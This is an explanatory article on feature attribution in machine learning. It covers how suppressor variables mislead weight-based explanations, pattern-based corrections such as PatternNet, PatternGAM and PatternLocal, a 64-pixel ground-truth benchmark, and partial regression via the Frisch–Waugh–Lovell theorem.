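For real EEG nobody knows the true map, so Haufe and colleagues checked the maps against a physical model. They extracted five components of the alpha rhythm, a strong oscillation at 8 to 13 cycles per second, from a five-minute recording of a person resting with closed eyes. If a component comes from one small area of the brain, a single simulated current source should reproduce its map on the scalp. The best-fitting sources reproduced the pattern maps with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, but the weight maps with correlations of only 0.27 to 0.56. The sources fitted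 to the patterns lay in plausible motor and visual areas, while those fitted to the weights all lay at the outer surface of the brain.

The weights and patterns differed less in brain scans of a macaque. The weights were largest at the right location and time delay, although the patterns were smoother and closer to known physiology. How far weights mislead depends on how much noise the channels share.

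### What the correction needs

The formula is exact only for linear models. It also requires the data, or at least the covariances, so someone who has only a decoder's published weights cannot calculate its pattern. The data must also come from the right population. If the noises in x1 and x2 were uncorrelated, the model x1 − 0.8·x2 would have the same weights but a pattern of 0.76 for x1 and −0.30 for x2.

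Covariances also have to be estimated well. For a single output, the analyst needs only each feature's covariance with that output, which is much easier to estimate than a full covariance matrix. But in a sample of 100 cases, chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.1, so a suppressor's pattern value will rarely be exactly zero.

As with the flat M-plot, x2's pattern value is zero only if the decoder removes all the noise it can. Haufe and colleagues derive how a penalty on large weights changes the pattern. In the two-feature example, a penalty of 1 (added to each feature's variance) gives weights in the ratio 1 to −0.4. The pattern value of x2 is then 24 percent of x1's, and this rises toward 40 percent as the penalty grows. Haufe and colleagues suggest checking a decoder's accuracy before interpreting its pattern. But high accuracy is a weak guarantee, because the decoder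 with weights of 1 and −0.4 is still right 92 percent of the time, against 95 percent for the best one.

### Neural networks and additive models

A neural network consists of layers of neurons, each of which adds up weighted inputs and usually passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017), by Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, introduced PatternNet and PatternAttribution, two methods that apply the pattern formula inside such a network. Both learn a separate pattern for each neuron, according to *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019). *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) explains that both assume a neuron's input consists of a signal that varies with its output and a distractor that its weights cancel. Both methods work backwards through the layers,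 but PatternNet replaces the weights with patterns, while PatternAttribution multiplies each weight by its pattern value.

Even when every neuron is corrected, the network's final scores can still credit a suppressor. Suppose one neuron computes x1 + x2, another passes on x2 unchanged, and a final neuron subtracts 1.8 times the second from the first. The network's output is x1 − 0.8·x2, the best linear model for the two-feature example. The final neuron's pattern correctly gives zero to the neuron that passes on x2. But the neuron that computes x1 + x2 has a pattern of 0.61 for x1 and 0.39 for x2, and both methods use these values as the final scores. The suppressor gets credit because the network mixes the features in one layer and removes the noise in the next. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* notes that both methods have also shown weaknesses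 on a benchmark of non-linear problems with suppressors.

Generalised additive models (GAMs) are simpler than neural networks. They replace each weight in a linear model with a curve, called a shape function, and add up the curves' values. Many researchers consider GAMs interpretable because anyone can plot the curves and look at them. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) urge caution about calling them interpretable, because the data may not determine a single set of curves.

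A curve can mislead even when the data determine it. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025) show in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* that suppressors get sloping curves for the same reason they get weights in linear models. In the two-feature example, the curves are the straight lines 5.56·x1 and −4.44·x2, and the second wrongly suggests that y = −1 is more common among cases with a high x2.

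PatternGAM, the method of Clark and colleagues, fits a separate logistic regression for each feature, with that feature's curve as the only input, and multiplies the curve by the resulting coefficient. For x2 the coefficient is zero, so the line becomes flat. For x1 it is 0.36, which turns 5.56·x1 into 2·x1, the log odds for someone who knows only x1. A more obvious correction is to calculate a pattern from each curve's covariance with the model's output, but Clark and colleagues point out that the result is hard to interpret because the curves can have arbitrary scales.

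Rescaling can also reverse a curve. If x2 contained a tenth of the target in addition to its noise, the model's line for x2 would fall by 3.89 per unit, while the corrected line would rise by 0.2. Clark and colleagues found such a feature when they modelled patient deaths in MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. It was somewhat informative about mortality, but the model used it in the opposite direction. They also found a classical suppressor and a feature that predicted death by itself but the full model did not use.

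### PatternLocal

PatternGAM corrects a whole model, and only an additive one. PatternLocal, which *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* introduced, corrects explanations of single predictions by any model. It works in four steps:

1. Choose a case to explain. For an image, the analyst may first group the pixels into small regions.
2. Use LIME or a similar method to fit a linear model that imitates the original model near that case.
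3. Take real cases from the training data and give each a weight that falls with its distance from the chosen case. The function that sets these weights is called a kernel.
4. Regress each feature on the linear model's output across the weighted cases. The slope is the feature's score.

The last step is to apply the pattern formula with local covariances. An optional penalty stabilises the scores when there are few nearby cases. The regression uses the linear model's output because, the paper argues, using the true target would explain the task rather than the model.

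The paper demonstrates the method on a problem in which the target is the sign of s1·s2, where s1 and s2 are independent normal signals. A disturbance d contaminates the features:

x1 = s1 + d

x2 = s2 − d

x3 = d

The best model computes (x1 − x3)·(x2 + x3), which equals s1·s2. Near any given case, its slopes are proportional to w1 = s2, w2 = s1 and w3 = s1 − s2. The suppressor x3 therefore has a non-zero slope unless the two signals are equal, so LIME and gradients assign it importance.

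According to the paper, PatternLocal gives x3 exactly zero. The proof uses the fact that w1 − w2 + w3 is always zero. If σ² is the variance of d, the covariances of x3 with x1, x2 and x3 are σ², −σ² and σ², so x3's covariance with the linear model's output is σ²·(w1 − w2 + w3) = 0.

But those are the covariances across all cases, while the method uses weighted ones. With a Gaussian (bell-shaped) kernel of width h, the local covariance matrix is (Σ⁻¹ + I/h²)⁻¹, where Σ is the ordinary covariance matrix and I is the identity matrix. If d has a variance of 1 and h is 1, the local covariances of x3 with the three features are 1/6, −1/6 and 1/3. Its covariance with the output is then

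(w1 − w2)/6 + w3/3 = w3/6

which is zero only if w3 is zero.

The suppressor's remaining score can be substantial. For s1 = 1, s2 = −1 and d = 0, the slopes are −1, 1 and 2, and PatternLocal with h = 1 changes them to −0.25, 0.25 and 0.25. The suppressor's score falls from twice the magnitude of the other two to the same magnitude.

A wider kernel works better, and at h = 10 the remainder is only about w3/100. With a very narrow kernel, the weighted cases spread almost equally in every direction, so the scores become proportional to the original slopes and the correction disappears. The paper's simulation shows scores close to zero for x3, and a wide kernel can produce such scores. An analyst who wants a truly local explanation has to accept that suppressors will get more credit.

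Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) write in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that PatternLocal satisfies the data-centred rule under well-defined conditions. This example does not meet those conditions with any kernel. Each of x1 and x2 is unrelated to the target on its own, like the two coins whose product is the target, so the rule would exclude both along with x3. PatternLocal gives x1 and x2 credit, as most people would want.

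### How PatternLocal scored

The paper tested the method on images whose informative pixels are known. One set has 40,000 images from the XAI-TRIS benchmark, which show tetromino shapes (the pieces from Tetris) in noise. Smoothing the noise turns background pixels into suppressors. The other set has 7,500 brain scans with artificial lesions, which a classifier sorts by lesion shape. Every classifier was at least 90 percent accurate.

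Two measures compare an explanation with the true pixels. The earth mover's distance is the average distance the importance would have to move to match the true map, as a fraction of the largest distance in the image. The importance mass error is the share of total importance that lies outside the true pixels. Lower is better for both.

On the tetromino images, PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes and when the shapes moved and rotated in uncorrelated noise. With moving shapes in smoothed noise, it still beat the other attribution methods but did no better than two simple edge detectors that ignore the model, and sometimes did worse. When the researchers gradually replaced uncorrelated noise with correlated noise in the two-shape problem, every method except PatternLocal got worse, which is good evidence that PatternLocal reduces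 the effect of suppressors.

The results on the brain scans were less favourable. The left half of the table includes all the importance in the image, and the right half includes only regions that score above 0.9.

| Method | Distance, all | Mass error, all | Distance, top | Mass error, top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
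| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| Sobel edge detector | 0.137 | 0.950 | 0.276 | 1.000 |

With all regions included, PatternLocal beat only LIME among nine methods. With the cut-off, it had the smallest distance, but 83 percent of its importance still lay outside the lesions. Five other methods had a smaller share outside the lesions, though their results varied greatly from scan to scan. The paper describes the cut-off as more realistic because people look mainly at the strongest regions, and it attributes part of the error to regions too coarse to follow the outline of a lesion.

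The tuning also makes the scores hard to transfer to practice. The researchers chose each method's settings to bring its explanations as close as possible to the true maps on a separate set of images. PatternLocal had four settings, including the width of the kernel, while several competitors had none. A hospital with real scans has no true maps, so it could not choose the settings this way.

PatternLocal also needs enough training cases near each case it explains, and a given pixel should show roughly the same thing in every image, as it nearly does in standardised medical scans but not in holiday photographs. The published version of the paper adds a test on EEG recordings of imagined movements and reports physiologically plausible explanations. This is weaker evidence than a match with a known answer, because an explanation can look plausible and still be wrong.

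### Does a pattern describe the model or the data?

For a decoder fitted by ordinary least squares, the weights equal Σx⁻¹ times the covariances of the features with the target. Multiplying by Σx, as the pattern formula does, cancels the inverse and leaves only those covariances. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge in their brain-imaging paper that the pattern is then no more informative than an analysis of one channel at a time. Anyone with the data could draw the same map without training a decoder, so a critic can reasonably object that the map describes the data, not the model.

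The objection goes further, because the formula depends on the weights only through the outputs they produce. Suppose a third sensor always gives the same reading as x1. If one decoder reads x1 and another reads the duplicate instead, their patterns are identical. An engineer who needs to know which decoder will fail when the duplicate breaks has to look at the weights.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* answers that weights cannot be interpreted without the data either. Weights of 1 and −0.8 would also be optimal for two features with independent noise, where x1 rises and x2 falls as the target increases. In that case x2 is informative, while in the two-feature example it only cancels noise. The weights are the same in both cases, so they cannot show which role x2 plays.

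The paper also questions what it means for a model to use a feature. If a patient's heart beats harder, the readings of both electrodes rise, and the output of a decoder that subtracts one from the other stays the same. The output changes only if one reading changes without the other, such as when an electrode comes loose. A physiologist would say that the decoder ignores the heartbeat, while a technician would say that it depends on the heartbeat electrode.

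A hiring model that gives weight to an applicant's sex raises the same question. The model may favour one sex, or it may be correcting another feature, such as a test on which men and women with equal ability score differently. The pattern helps separate these cases, because a value of zero means that men and women get the same average output. A regulator who also wants to know whether changing the entry for sex would change an individual applicant's decision needs the weight, because the pattern does not show this.

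## Images of 64 pixels with a known answer

Haufe and colleagues simulated recordings on an 8-by-8 grid for their brain-imaging paper. Wilming and colleagues later based a benchmark on this simulation, treating the 64 values as the pixels of a small image and running more than a dozen attribution methods on linear classifiers of such images. Other researchers had already tested attribution methods on artificial data, but had not systematically studied the correlated noise that turns features into suppressors. The benchmark relies on a formal definition of importance, and researchers still disagree about whether a method that violates it is wrong.

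### The definition

Wilming and colleagues distinguish two sets of features. Let X_d be feature number d and Y the target. The data-centred set is

F_dep = {d : X_d and Y are statistically dependent}

A feature x_d is dependent on y if the joint probability p(x_d, y) differs from p(x_d)·p(y) for some pair of values. The model-centred set, F_model, contains the features that influence the model's decisions. For a linear model, these are the features with non-zero weights. The study does not define the set for more complex models. In the two-feature example, F_dep contains only x1, while F_model contains both x1 and x2.

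The definition requires every feature that an attribution method marks as important to belong to F_dep. A feature in F_dep need not be important, because the model may not use it, and the definition does not rank the features that qualify. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues turn the same idea into a requirement for methods. A method has what they call the statistical association property if any statistically significant non-zero score implies that the feature is associated with the target. They describe the property as necessary but not sufficient; even a method that gave every feature a score of zero would have it.

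Because the rule examines features one at a time, it also excludes features that are informative only jointly, which Martin and Haufe criticize. It also misses real influences that other influences happen to cancel. In König and colleagues' exam example, attending the review session raises a student's score but has no association with it, so attendance is outside F_dep. Wilming and colleagues consider such cancellation irrelevant in practice. That seems hasty, since it is not unusual for students to skip a session because they have already done the homework.

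### Making the images

Each image x is a list of 64 brightness values with three ingredients:

x = λ1·a·y + λ2·d·ρ + λ3·η

The researchers build a dataset in five steps:

1. For each image, draw the target y, which is +1 or −1 equally often. Multiply it by the signal pattern a, which has one blob in the upper left corner and another, with the opposite sign, in the lower left.
2. Draw a number ρ from a normal distribution, independently of y. Multiply it by the distractor pattern d, which has blobs in the upper left and upper right corners.
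3. Draw noise η for all 64 pixels, with random correlations between them.
4. Rescale the three ingredients so that each has the same total size over the dataset.
5. Add them up with weights that sum to 1. The signal strength λ1 is 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 or 0.08, and the distractor and the noise share the rest equally.

The upper left corner corresponds to x1, since it contains both signal and distractor. The upper right corner corresponds to x2, since a classifier can use the distractor there to subtract it from the upper left. The lower left corner has signal without distractor. Because the noise is correlated across the whole image, pixels outside all the blobs can also act as suppressors by helping to cancel it. The distractor mainly makes suppressors easy to see on a map.

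The answer key consists of the pixels where a is not zero. No estimation is involved, because the researchers put the signal there themselves.

For each signal strength, they generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, with 800 for training and 200 for validation. They trained a logistic regression and, for attribution methods that work only on neural networks, a single-layer network that should learn the same weights. Validation accuracy was 50 percent with no signal, as expected, and almost perfect at a strength of 0.08. Even at that strength, the signal made up only about 1.5 percent of the total variation in the images, so a large part of the classifier's work was removing noise.

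### Two scores for a map

An attribution method gives each pixel a score. Wilming and colleagues ignore the signs of these scores and compare the resulting map with the answer key in two ways.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random informative pixel scores higher than a random uninformative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

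The other score is precision at 90 percent specificity. The researchers highlight every pixel above a cut-off. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that are informative, and specificity is the share of uninformative pixels left unhighlighted. They choose the lowest cut-off that keeps specificity at 90 percent or more and report the precision there.

They added this score because the answer key lists the pixels a method may highlight, but a method need not highlight them all. A classifier can do well using only some of the informative pixels, and an accurate map would then leave the others blank. Under the definition, though, highlighting a pixel unrelated to the target is always an error. The score is therefore meant to penalize false positives much more than misses.

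As worded, it does not quite do that. Suppose 8 pixels are informative and 56 are not, as in a harder version of the benchmark. The lowest permitted cut-off lets in 5 uninformative pixels. A map that ranks all 8 informative pixels first has a precision of 8/13, or 62 percent, while a map that ranks 4 of them first and the other 4 last has a precision of 4/9, or 44 percent. Missing informative pixels therefore lowers the score, and even a perfect map scores well below 100 percent. The study reports near-perfect performance for the best methods, so its code presumably uses a stricter cut-off than the text describes.

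Both scores are also less strict than the definition. AUROC depends only on how a method ranks the features, so a method can assign suppressors substantial importance and still reach an AUROC of 1. The weights 1 and −0.8 from the two-feature example violate the statistical association property, but their AUROC is 1 because x1 has the larger weight.

### Which methods found the signal

With no signal in the images, every method performed at chance level. Large differences appeared once there was something to find.

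| Method | Performance with a clear signal |
|---|---|
| Activation pattern, FIRM, PatternNet, PatternAttribution | close to perfect |
| Correlation of each pixel with the output | slightly worse, more variable |
| SHAP, layer-wise relevance propagation, deep Taylor decomposition | moderate |
| LIME, permutation importance | AUROC levels off near 0.6 |
| Anchors | poor |

Layer-wise relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition pass a neural network's output back through its layers and divide it among the inputs. Anchors searches for a small set of features that is enough to keep the prediction the same for similar cases.

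An AUROC of 0.6 means that a method ranks four out of ten pairs of pixels wrongly. Strengthening the signal soon stopped improving the results for LIME and permutation importance, which suggests that their errors were not caused by a lack of information. On the example maps, permutation importance and layer-wise relevance propagation gave much less importance to the lower left corner, where the signal is undisturbed, than to the upper right corner, which has no signal. SHAP did only moderately well, even with the software option that accounts for correlations between features. This is expected from the two-feature example, where conditional SHAP gives x2 a non-zero score.

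Permutation importance and Anchors had lower AUROC than the other methods partly because they highlight only a few pixels and leave many informative ones blank. The gap was smaller for precision, but the ranking of methods was similar.

Correlation did worse than the activation pattern because the distractor adds variance in the upper left corner, which lowers those pixels' correlation with the output but not their covariance with it.

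Wilming and colleagues also ran a harder version, where the signal appears only in the upper left corner and the distractor overlaps it. The classifiers had to rely more on the upper right corner, and the precision of the methods that assign importance to suppressors dropped considerably.

The activation pattern's success is less impressive than it looks in the table, because the activation pattern is an estimate of the signal pattern a, and the answer key is the set of pixels where a is not zero. The benchmark shows which methods satisfy the definition, but not whether the definition is a good one.

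PatternNet and PatternAttribution also did best on the maps for single images, but this result raises a similar doubt. Wilming and colleagues noticed that these maps hardly resembled the images they were supposed to explain and looked instead like the average map for the whole dataset. This didn't lower the methods' scores, because the correct answer is the same for every image.

### An exact description that fails

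The weights and constant term of a linear classifier are enough to calculate every prediction it makes. Yet in the benchmark's example maps, the weights highlight the upper right corner, which is an error according to the answer key.

In the example with eleven sensors, the suppressor's weight outranks that of every informative sensor, so the AUROC of the weights is 0, the worst possible value. A list that gave every informative sensor 1 and the suppressor 0 would have an AUROC of 1, but nobody could use it to reproduce any of the model's predictions.

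Whether that verdict is absurd or sensible depends on what people want explanations for.

### The argument from use

Haufe and colleagues argue that three purposes developers commonly advertise for their attribution methods each require an association with the target.

One use of explanations is checking models. A radiologist will probably trust a cancer diagnosis if the explanation highlights tissue that looks cancerous, and may dismiss the model if it highlights tissue known to be harmless. Dismissing the model is a mistake if it uses the harmless tissue to correct for, say, the overall brightness of the scan.

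The same goes for shortcut learning, where a model relies on an accidental clue, such as a watermark that appears mostly on images of one class. *Explainable AI needs formalization* and *Feature salience* both discuss watermarks. The latter points out that a watermark can also be a suppressor, in which case a high score for it is not evidence of a shortcut, and that attribution scores alone are not enough to distinguish the two cases. It adds that a model trained to suppress a disturbance does not necessarily become less accurate when the suppressor is missing.

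The two-feature example supports this only in part. If the shared noise vanishes from both features, the model stays 95 percent accurate. If x2 goes blank while the noise in x1 remains, accuracy falls to 84 percent. An engineer therefore has reason to worry about x2 even though it is not a shortcut.

The definition fits scientific discovery best. Researchers who use a model to find genes or brain regions related to a disease want candidates for further experiments, and an experiment on a suppressor would be wasted.

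The last purpose is finding something to change. An applicant turned down for a loan by a bank's model may conclude from an explanation that they should earn more. Haufe and colleagues note that people usually expect such a change to affect the real outcome, here the chance of repayment, as well as the model's output. Changing x2 cannot affect the real outcome. Changing a feature in F_dep may not affect it either, because a symptom is associated with a disease, yet treating the symptom may leave the disease untouched. Nor is belonging to F_dep strictly necessary, as the review session shows. Advice on what to change needs causal knowledge, which association alone does not provide.

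The argument is strong for discovery, good for some kinds of checking, and weak for interventions. Wilming and colleagues concede that knowing which inputs strongly influence a model can be useful for debugging. They object that one learns little from a model's response to a single input if that input never varies independently in practice.

### Faithful to the model

Most researchers who evaluate explanations instead judge them by their faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines this as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and separates it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In its example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of that prediction. If the explanation is convincing but does not describe what the model did, the judge may be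 worse off than with no explanation.

Reviews of the field have adopted this standard. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) defines the correctness of an explanation as its faithfulness to the model, whether or not the model predicts well. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations. They equate faithfulness with technical correctness and write that a ground truth would require knowing the model's internal reasoning. On that view, the benchmark's answer key is not a ground truth for explanations, because it contains no information about the model.

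Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) defend the model-centred view in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, writing that "being true to the model is the best choice for most applications". They tested this on a model trained on data from a lending platform to predict which borrowers will default. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP scores, set the highest-ranked ones to their average values one after another, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much faster when the scores used marginal expectations than when they used conditional ones, because the conditional version spreads credit to features that have little effect on the output.

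That is useful to an applicant who wants the bank to approve a loan. But the experiment measured the model's prediction, not whether anyone repaid a loan, so it does not address Haufe and colleagues' objection about real outcomes.

Chen and colleagues recommend conditional expectations for discovery. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. A regression that favours few non-zero weights tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional SHAP scores gave some credit to the dropped genes and recovered more of the 40. The method helps when a model has overlooked an informative feature in favour of a proxy, but it still credits a suppressor such as x2, so being true to the data in this sense does not mean satisfying the statistical association property.

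### Answer keys taken from the model

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, set out the choice in plain terms. A ground truth can describe the process that generated the data, or it can describe the behaviour of the model. They choose the model, even if it relies on spurious correlations, and criticise earlier benchmarks whose ground truth is independent of it. Their answer key comes from interventions. They remove one component of the input and record the change:

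importance of j = output for the full input − output without j

If x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, and removing a feature means setting it to its average of zero, the model x1 − 0.8·x2 outputs −0.6 for the full input, 1 without x2 and −1.6 without x1. By this test, the correct scores are 1 for x1 and −1.6 for x2, which are the scores that integrated gradients and marginal SHAP give. The 64-pixel benchmark would count the nonzero score for x2 as a false positive.

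The circularity is the same as before, with the roles reversed. Methods score better when the answer key is based on the same operation they use, whether that is calculating covariances or removing inputs.

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object to scoring explanations against any fixed answer key. Under their principle of model relativism, explanations should depend on the model, so a test should not always prefer the same explanation when the model changes. They criticise image benchmarks that reward a map for highlighting the right region whether or not the model used it. The objection applies to the 64-pixel images, because explanations of a classifier that reads only the lower left corner and of one that subtracts the distractor are scored against the same key, although the two classifiers would fail under different conditions.

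Wilming and colleagues can reply that their key only identifies the pixels that a map should not highlight, and that these are the same for every model. This reply works for the definition but less well for AUROC, because AUROC penalises a map for leaving out informative pixels that the classifier ignores.

Rawal and colleagues also reject tests that feed the model artificial inputs, for much the same reason as Wilming and colleagues. Their own test, AXE, measures how well the features that an explanation ranks highest predict the model's output across real cases. In the two-feature example, the output of the best model is statistically independent of x2, so an explanation that ranks x2 first does no better than guessing if the test allows only one feature. If the test allows two, x2 is indispensable, because x1 and x2 together determine the output. Under a standard that refers only to the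 model, a suppressor can therefore count as useless or indispensable, depending on how many features the test allows.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026) take the model-centred view most literally in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They argue that if an explanation describes how a model uses its features, we should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it. They read off the effect of each feature, add the effects up, and compare the sum with the model's output on new cases. For the two-feature example, the partial dependence curves x1 and −0.8·x2 add up to the model exactly. Marginal plots recover only about 70 percent of the output's variation because they are flat for x2 and so leave out the suppressor.

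The model-centred side has no agreed measure, though. In Selbæk and Hammer's experiments, the best method depended on how strongly the features were related. SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence when features were independent, but it did best on real data with dependent features. Selbæk and Hammer also deliberately damaged explanations to test which established measures would detect the damage. Measures of complexity and sparseness gave damaged explanations better scores than intact ones.

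### When x2 belongs in the answer

Haufe and colleagues accept that people need different explanations for different purposes. They write that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know every feature the model uses. The benchmark's answer key is wrong for that developer, because deleting x2 makes the predictions less accurate.

| Question | Does x2 belong in the answer? |
|---|---|
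| Which measurements are related to the target? | no |
| Which inputs can a developer delete without loss? | x2 has to stay |
| Which sensors need a backup? | yes |
| Which change to the inputs would alter the decision? | yes |
| Which change would alter the real outcome? | no, but association does not settle it for other features |
| Does the model exploit an accidental clue? | no, but only F_dep and F_model together can show this |

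For the last question, Wilming and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the analyst keeps only the features that the model uses and that are also associated with the target. In the sensor example, this leaves the ten informative sensors. The analyst would do better to report the eleventh separately than to discard it, since a feature that the model uses but that has no association with the target is either a suppressor, a feature that matters only in combination with others, or a sign of a badly fitted model.

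The two sets conflict because the noise is correlated across pixels. If it were uncorrelated, the best linear classifier would give zero weight to every pixel without signal, and F_dep and F_model would be identical. For a similar reason, Chen and colleagues suggest rewriting models in terms of independent underlying factors, so that nobody has to choose between explaining the model and explaining the data.

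## Regressing each feature on the others

Since suppressors depend on correlated noise, an analyst can try to remove the correlation before training a model. One way is to predict each feature from the others and keep only the residual. Clark and colleagues show that this procedure, partial regression, brings the weight of x2 in the two-feature example to zero. The procedure also puts information about the target into x2, which had none before.

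### Residuals and the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem

A residual is what is left of a feature after subtracting its best linear prediction from other features. In the two-feature example, x1 has a variance of 2, x2 has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. The slope of a regression on one predictor is the covariance divided by the predictor's variance. The best prediction of x1 is therefore 0.8·x2, the best prediction of x2 is 0.4·x1, and the residuals are

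r1 = x1 − 0.8·x2

r2 = x2 − 0.4·x1

Residuals also explain where regression weights come from. According to the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, an analyst can find the weight of x2 in a regression on both features in two steps:

1. Regress x2 on x1 and keep the residual r2.
2. Regress the target on r2 alone. The slope is the weight of x2 in the joint regression.

The covariance of r2 with the target is −0.4 and the variance of r2 is 0.68, so the slope is −0.59, the same weight as before. With more features, let r_j be the residual of feature j after regression on all the others. Its weight is then

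w_j = Cov(r_j, y) / Var(r_j)

The statistician Udny Yule published an early form of this result in 1907. In 1933 the economists Ragnar Frisch and Frederick Waugh used it to settle a dispute about time trends. Some economists removed the trend from every data series before a regression, while others added time as a predictor. Frisch and Waugh proved that both methods give the same weights. In 1963 Michael Lovell extended the proof to any set of predictors.

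*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) stresses that the analyst must replace the feature with its residual, whereas doing the same to the target makes no difference. Replacing only the target and leaving x2 as it is gives a slope of −0.4 instead of −0.59.

Economists often read such a weight as the effect of one variable with the others held constant. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, warns against taking this literally, because the theorem is purely algebraic and doesn't involve actually holding any variable constant. For example, changing the suppressor x2 would not change y, even though x2 has a nonzero weight.

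### How the weight of x2 becomes zero

Partial regression replaces every feature with its residual and then trains the model on the residuals. In the two-feature example, the model receives r1 and r2 instead of x1 and x2. No information is lost, because both original features can be calculated from the two residuals. The best linear model therefore produces the same output as before, a multiple of x1 − 0.8·x2. Since r1 equals x1 − 0.8·x2, the model can produce this output from r1 alone. Linear regression now gives r1 a weight of 0.74 and r2 a weight of 0, and Clark and colleagues derive the zero weight for every noise correlation and variance.

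Many attribution methods that credited x2 now give r2 a score of zero. The gradient is zero, marginal SHAP and integrated gradients multiply by a weight of zero, and shuffling r2 does not change accuracy.

Activation patterns do the opposite. Their value was zero for x2 but is −0.4 for r2, because r2 correlates with the model's output. The M-plot was also flat for x2 but is not flat for r2.

The model also still depends on the sensor that records x2, even though r2 has no weight, because calculating r1 requires x2. The subtraction now happens during data preparation instead of in the model. If the sensor fails and its reading is replaced by its average of zero, accuracy drops from 95 to 84 percent, as it did before. An engineer who looked only at the weights might remove the sensor and break the system.

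### How the target gets into the second residual

Writing r2 in terms of the target and the noises gives

r2 = x2 − 0.4·x1 = −0.4·y + (n2 − 0.4·n1)

Since x1 contains the target y, subtracting 0.4·x1 from x2 leaves a residual, r2, that contains −0.4·y. The noise in r2 has a variance of 0.52. There is a 0.78 probability that a random case with y = −1 has a higher r2 than one with y = +1, so r2 alone has an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.5 for x2. The sign of r2 predicts the target correctly 71 percent of the time. In a regression, r2 alone explains 24 percent of the target's variation, exactly the share that x2 adds to x1.

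The same thing happens in the medical example, where the disease and being male each raise a marker reading by 4. Suppose half the patients are men and half of each sex are ill. Regressing sex on the reading gives these residuals:

| Patient | Reading | Sex | Predicted sex | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy woman | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ill woman | 14 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Healthy man | 14 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
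| Ill man | 18 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A patient's sex does not help a doctor guess whether the patient is ill. But when sex is regressed on the other features, everyone with a residual of −0.5 is ill and everyone with a residual of 0.5 is healthy. The residual column therefore contains information about the diagnosis, though it may still be labelled "sex".

This is the collider bias that Martin and Haufe connect with suppression. Both the marker reading and x1 are colliders. Regressing x2 on x1 adjusts for x1, which creates the association that appears in the residual.

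The model ignores r2 even though r2 is informative, because r2 is a noisy copy of r1:

r2 = −0.4·r1 + 0.68·x2

The second term is noise, unrelated to both the target and r1. Partial regression has therefore turned the suppressor into a proxy for r1, so r2 adds no information about the target once r1 is known.

### The residuals are still correlated

Regression makes r1 uncorrelated with x2 and r2 uncorrelated with x1, but r1 and r2 can still be correlated with each other. The original features have a correlation of 0.57, and the residuals have a correlation of −0.57. With two features, regressing each on the other always reverses the sign of the correlation and leaves its size unchanged.

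Applying partial regression a second time returns the original features, each multiplied by a constant. The residual of r1 after regression on r2 is 0.68·x1, and the residual of r2 after regression on r1 is 0.68·x2. The same happens with more than two features. If the first round had removed the correlation, the second would have left the residuals unchanged.

Erickson and Rydén (2025), in *Non-asymptotic Estimation of Sparse Partial Correlation via Joint Partial Regression*, set out the algebra for any number of features. Let P be the inverse of the features' covariance matrix. Each diagonal entry P_jj equals 1/Var(r_j), so it is large if the other features predict feature j well. The partial correlation of two features is their correlation once all other features are accounted for. The correlation of their residuals is minus this value, and equals P_jk / √(P_jj·P_kk). Residuals are therefore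 uncorrelated only if the features have no partial correlations. The review *Covariance Estimation* (2012) explains that the covariance matrix describes the dependence between pairs of features, and its inverse describes that dependence given all the other features.

### The rule for any number of features

A short derivation shows that the zero for x2 still holds with more than two features. Clark and colleagues write that it holds only for two, arguing that a residual depends on all the other features, so "when dimensionality increases, this will not hold".

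Let ŷ be the output of a linear model, written in terms of the residuals:

ŷ = v1·r1 + v2·r2 + … + vp·rp

The weights v follow in three steps:

1. Take the covariance of both sides with the original feature x_j. Every residual except r_j is uncorrelated with x_j, so only one term remains, and Cov(x_j, ŷ) = v_j·Cov(x_j, r_j).
2. Split x_j into r_j and the part that the other features predict. These parts are uncorrelated, so Cov(x_j, r_j) = Var(r_j).
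3. Divide by Var(r_j), which is the same as multiplying by P_jj.

The result is

v_j = P_jj·Cov(x_j, ŷ)

Each feature's covariance with the output is its value in the activation pattern, up to scale. Retraining a linear model on the residuals therefore gives the activation pattern with each feature's value multiplied by its own positive factor, P_jj.

In a least-squares model, the errors are uncorrelated with the features, so the output can be replaced by the target in this formula. The weights on the residuals and the weights on the original features then look almost the same:

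weight on x_j = Cov(r_j, y) / Var(r_j)

weight on r_j = Cov(x_j, y) / Var(r_j)

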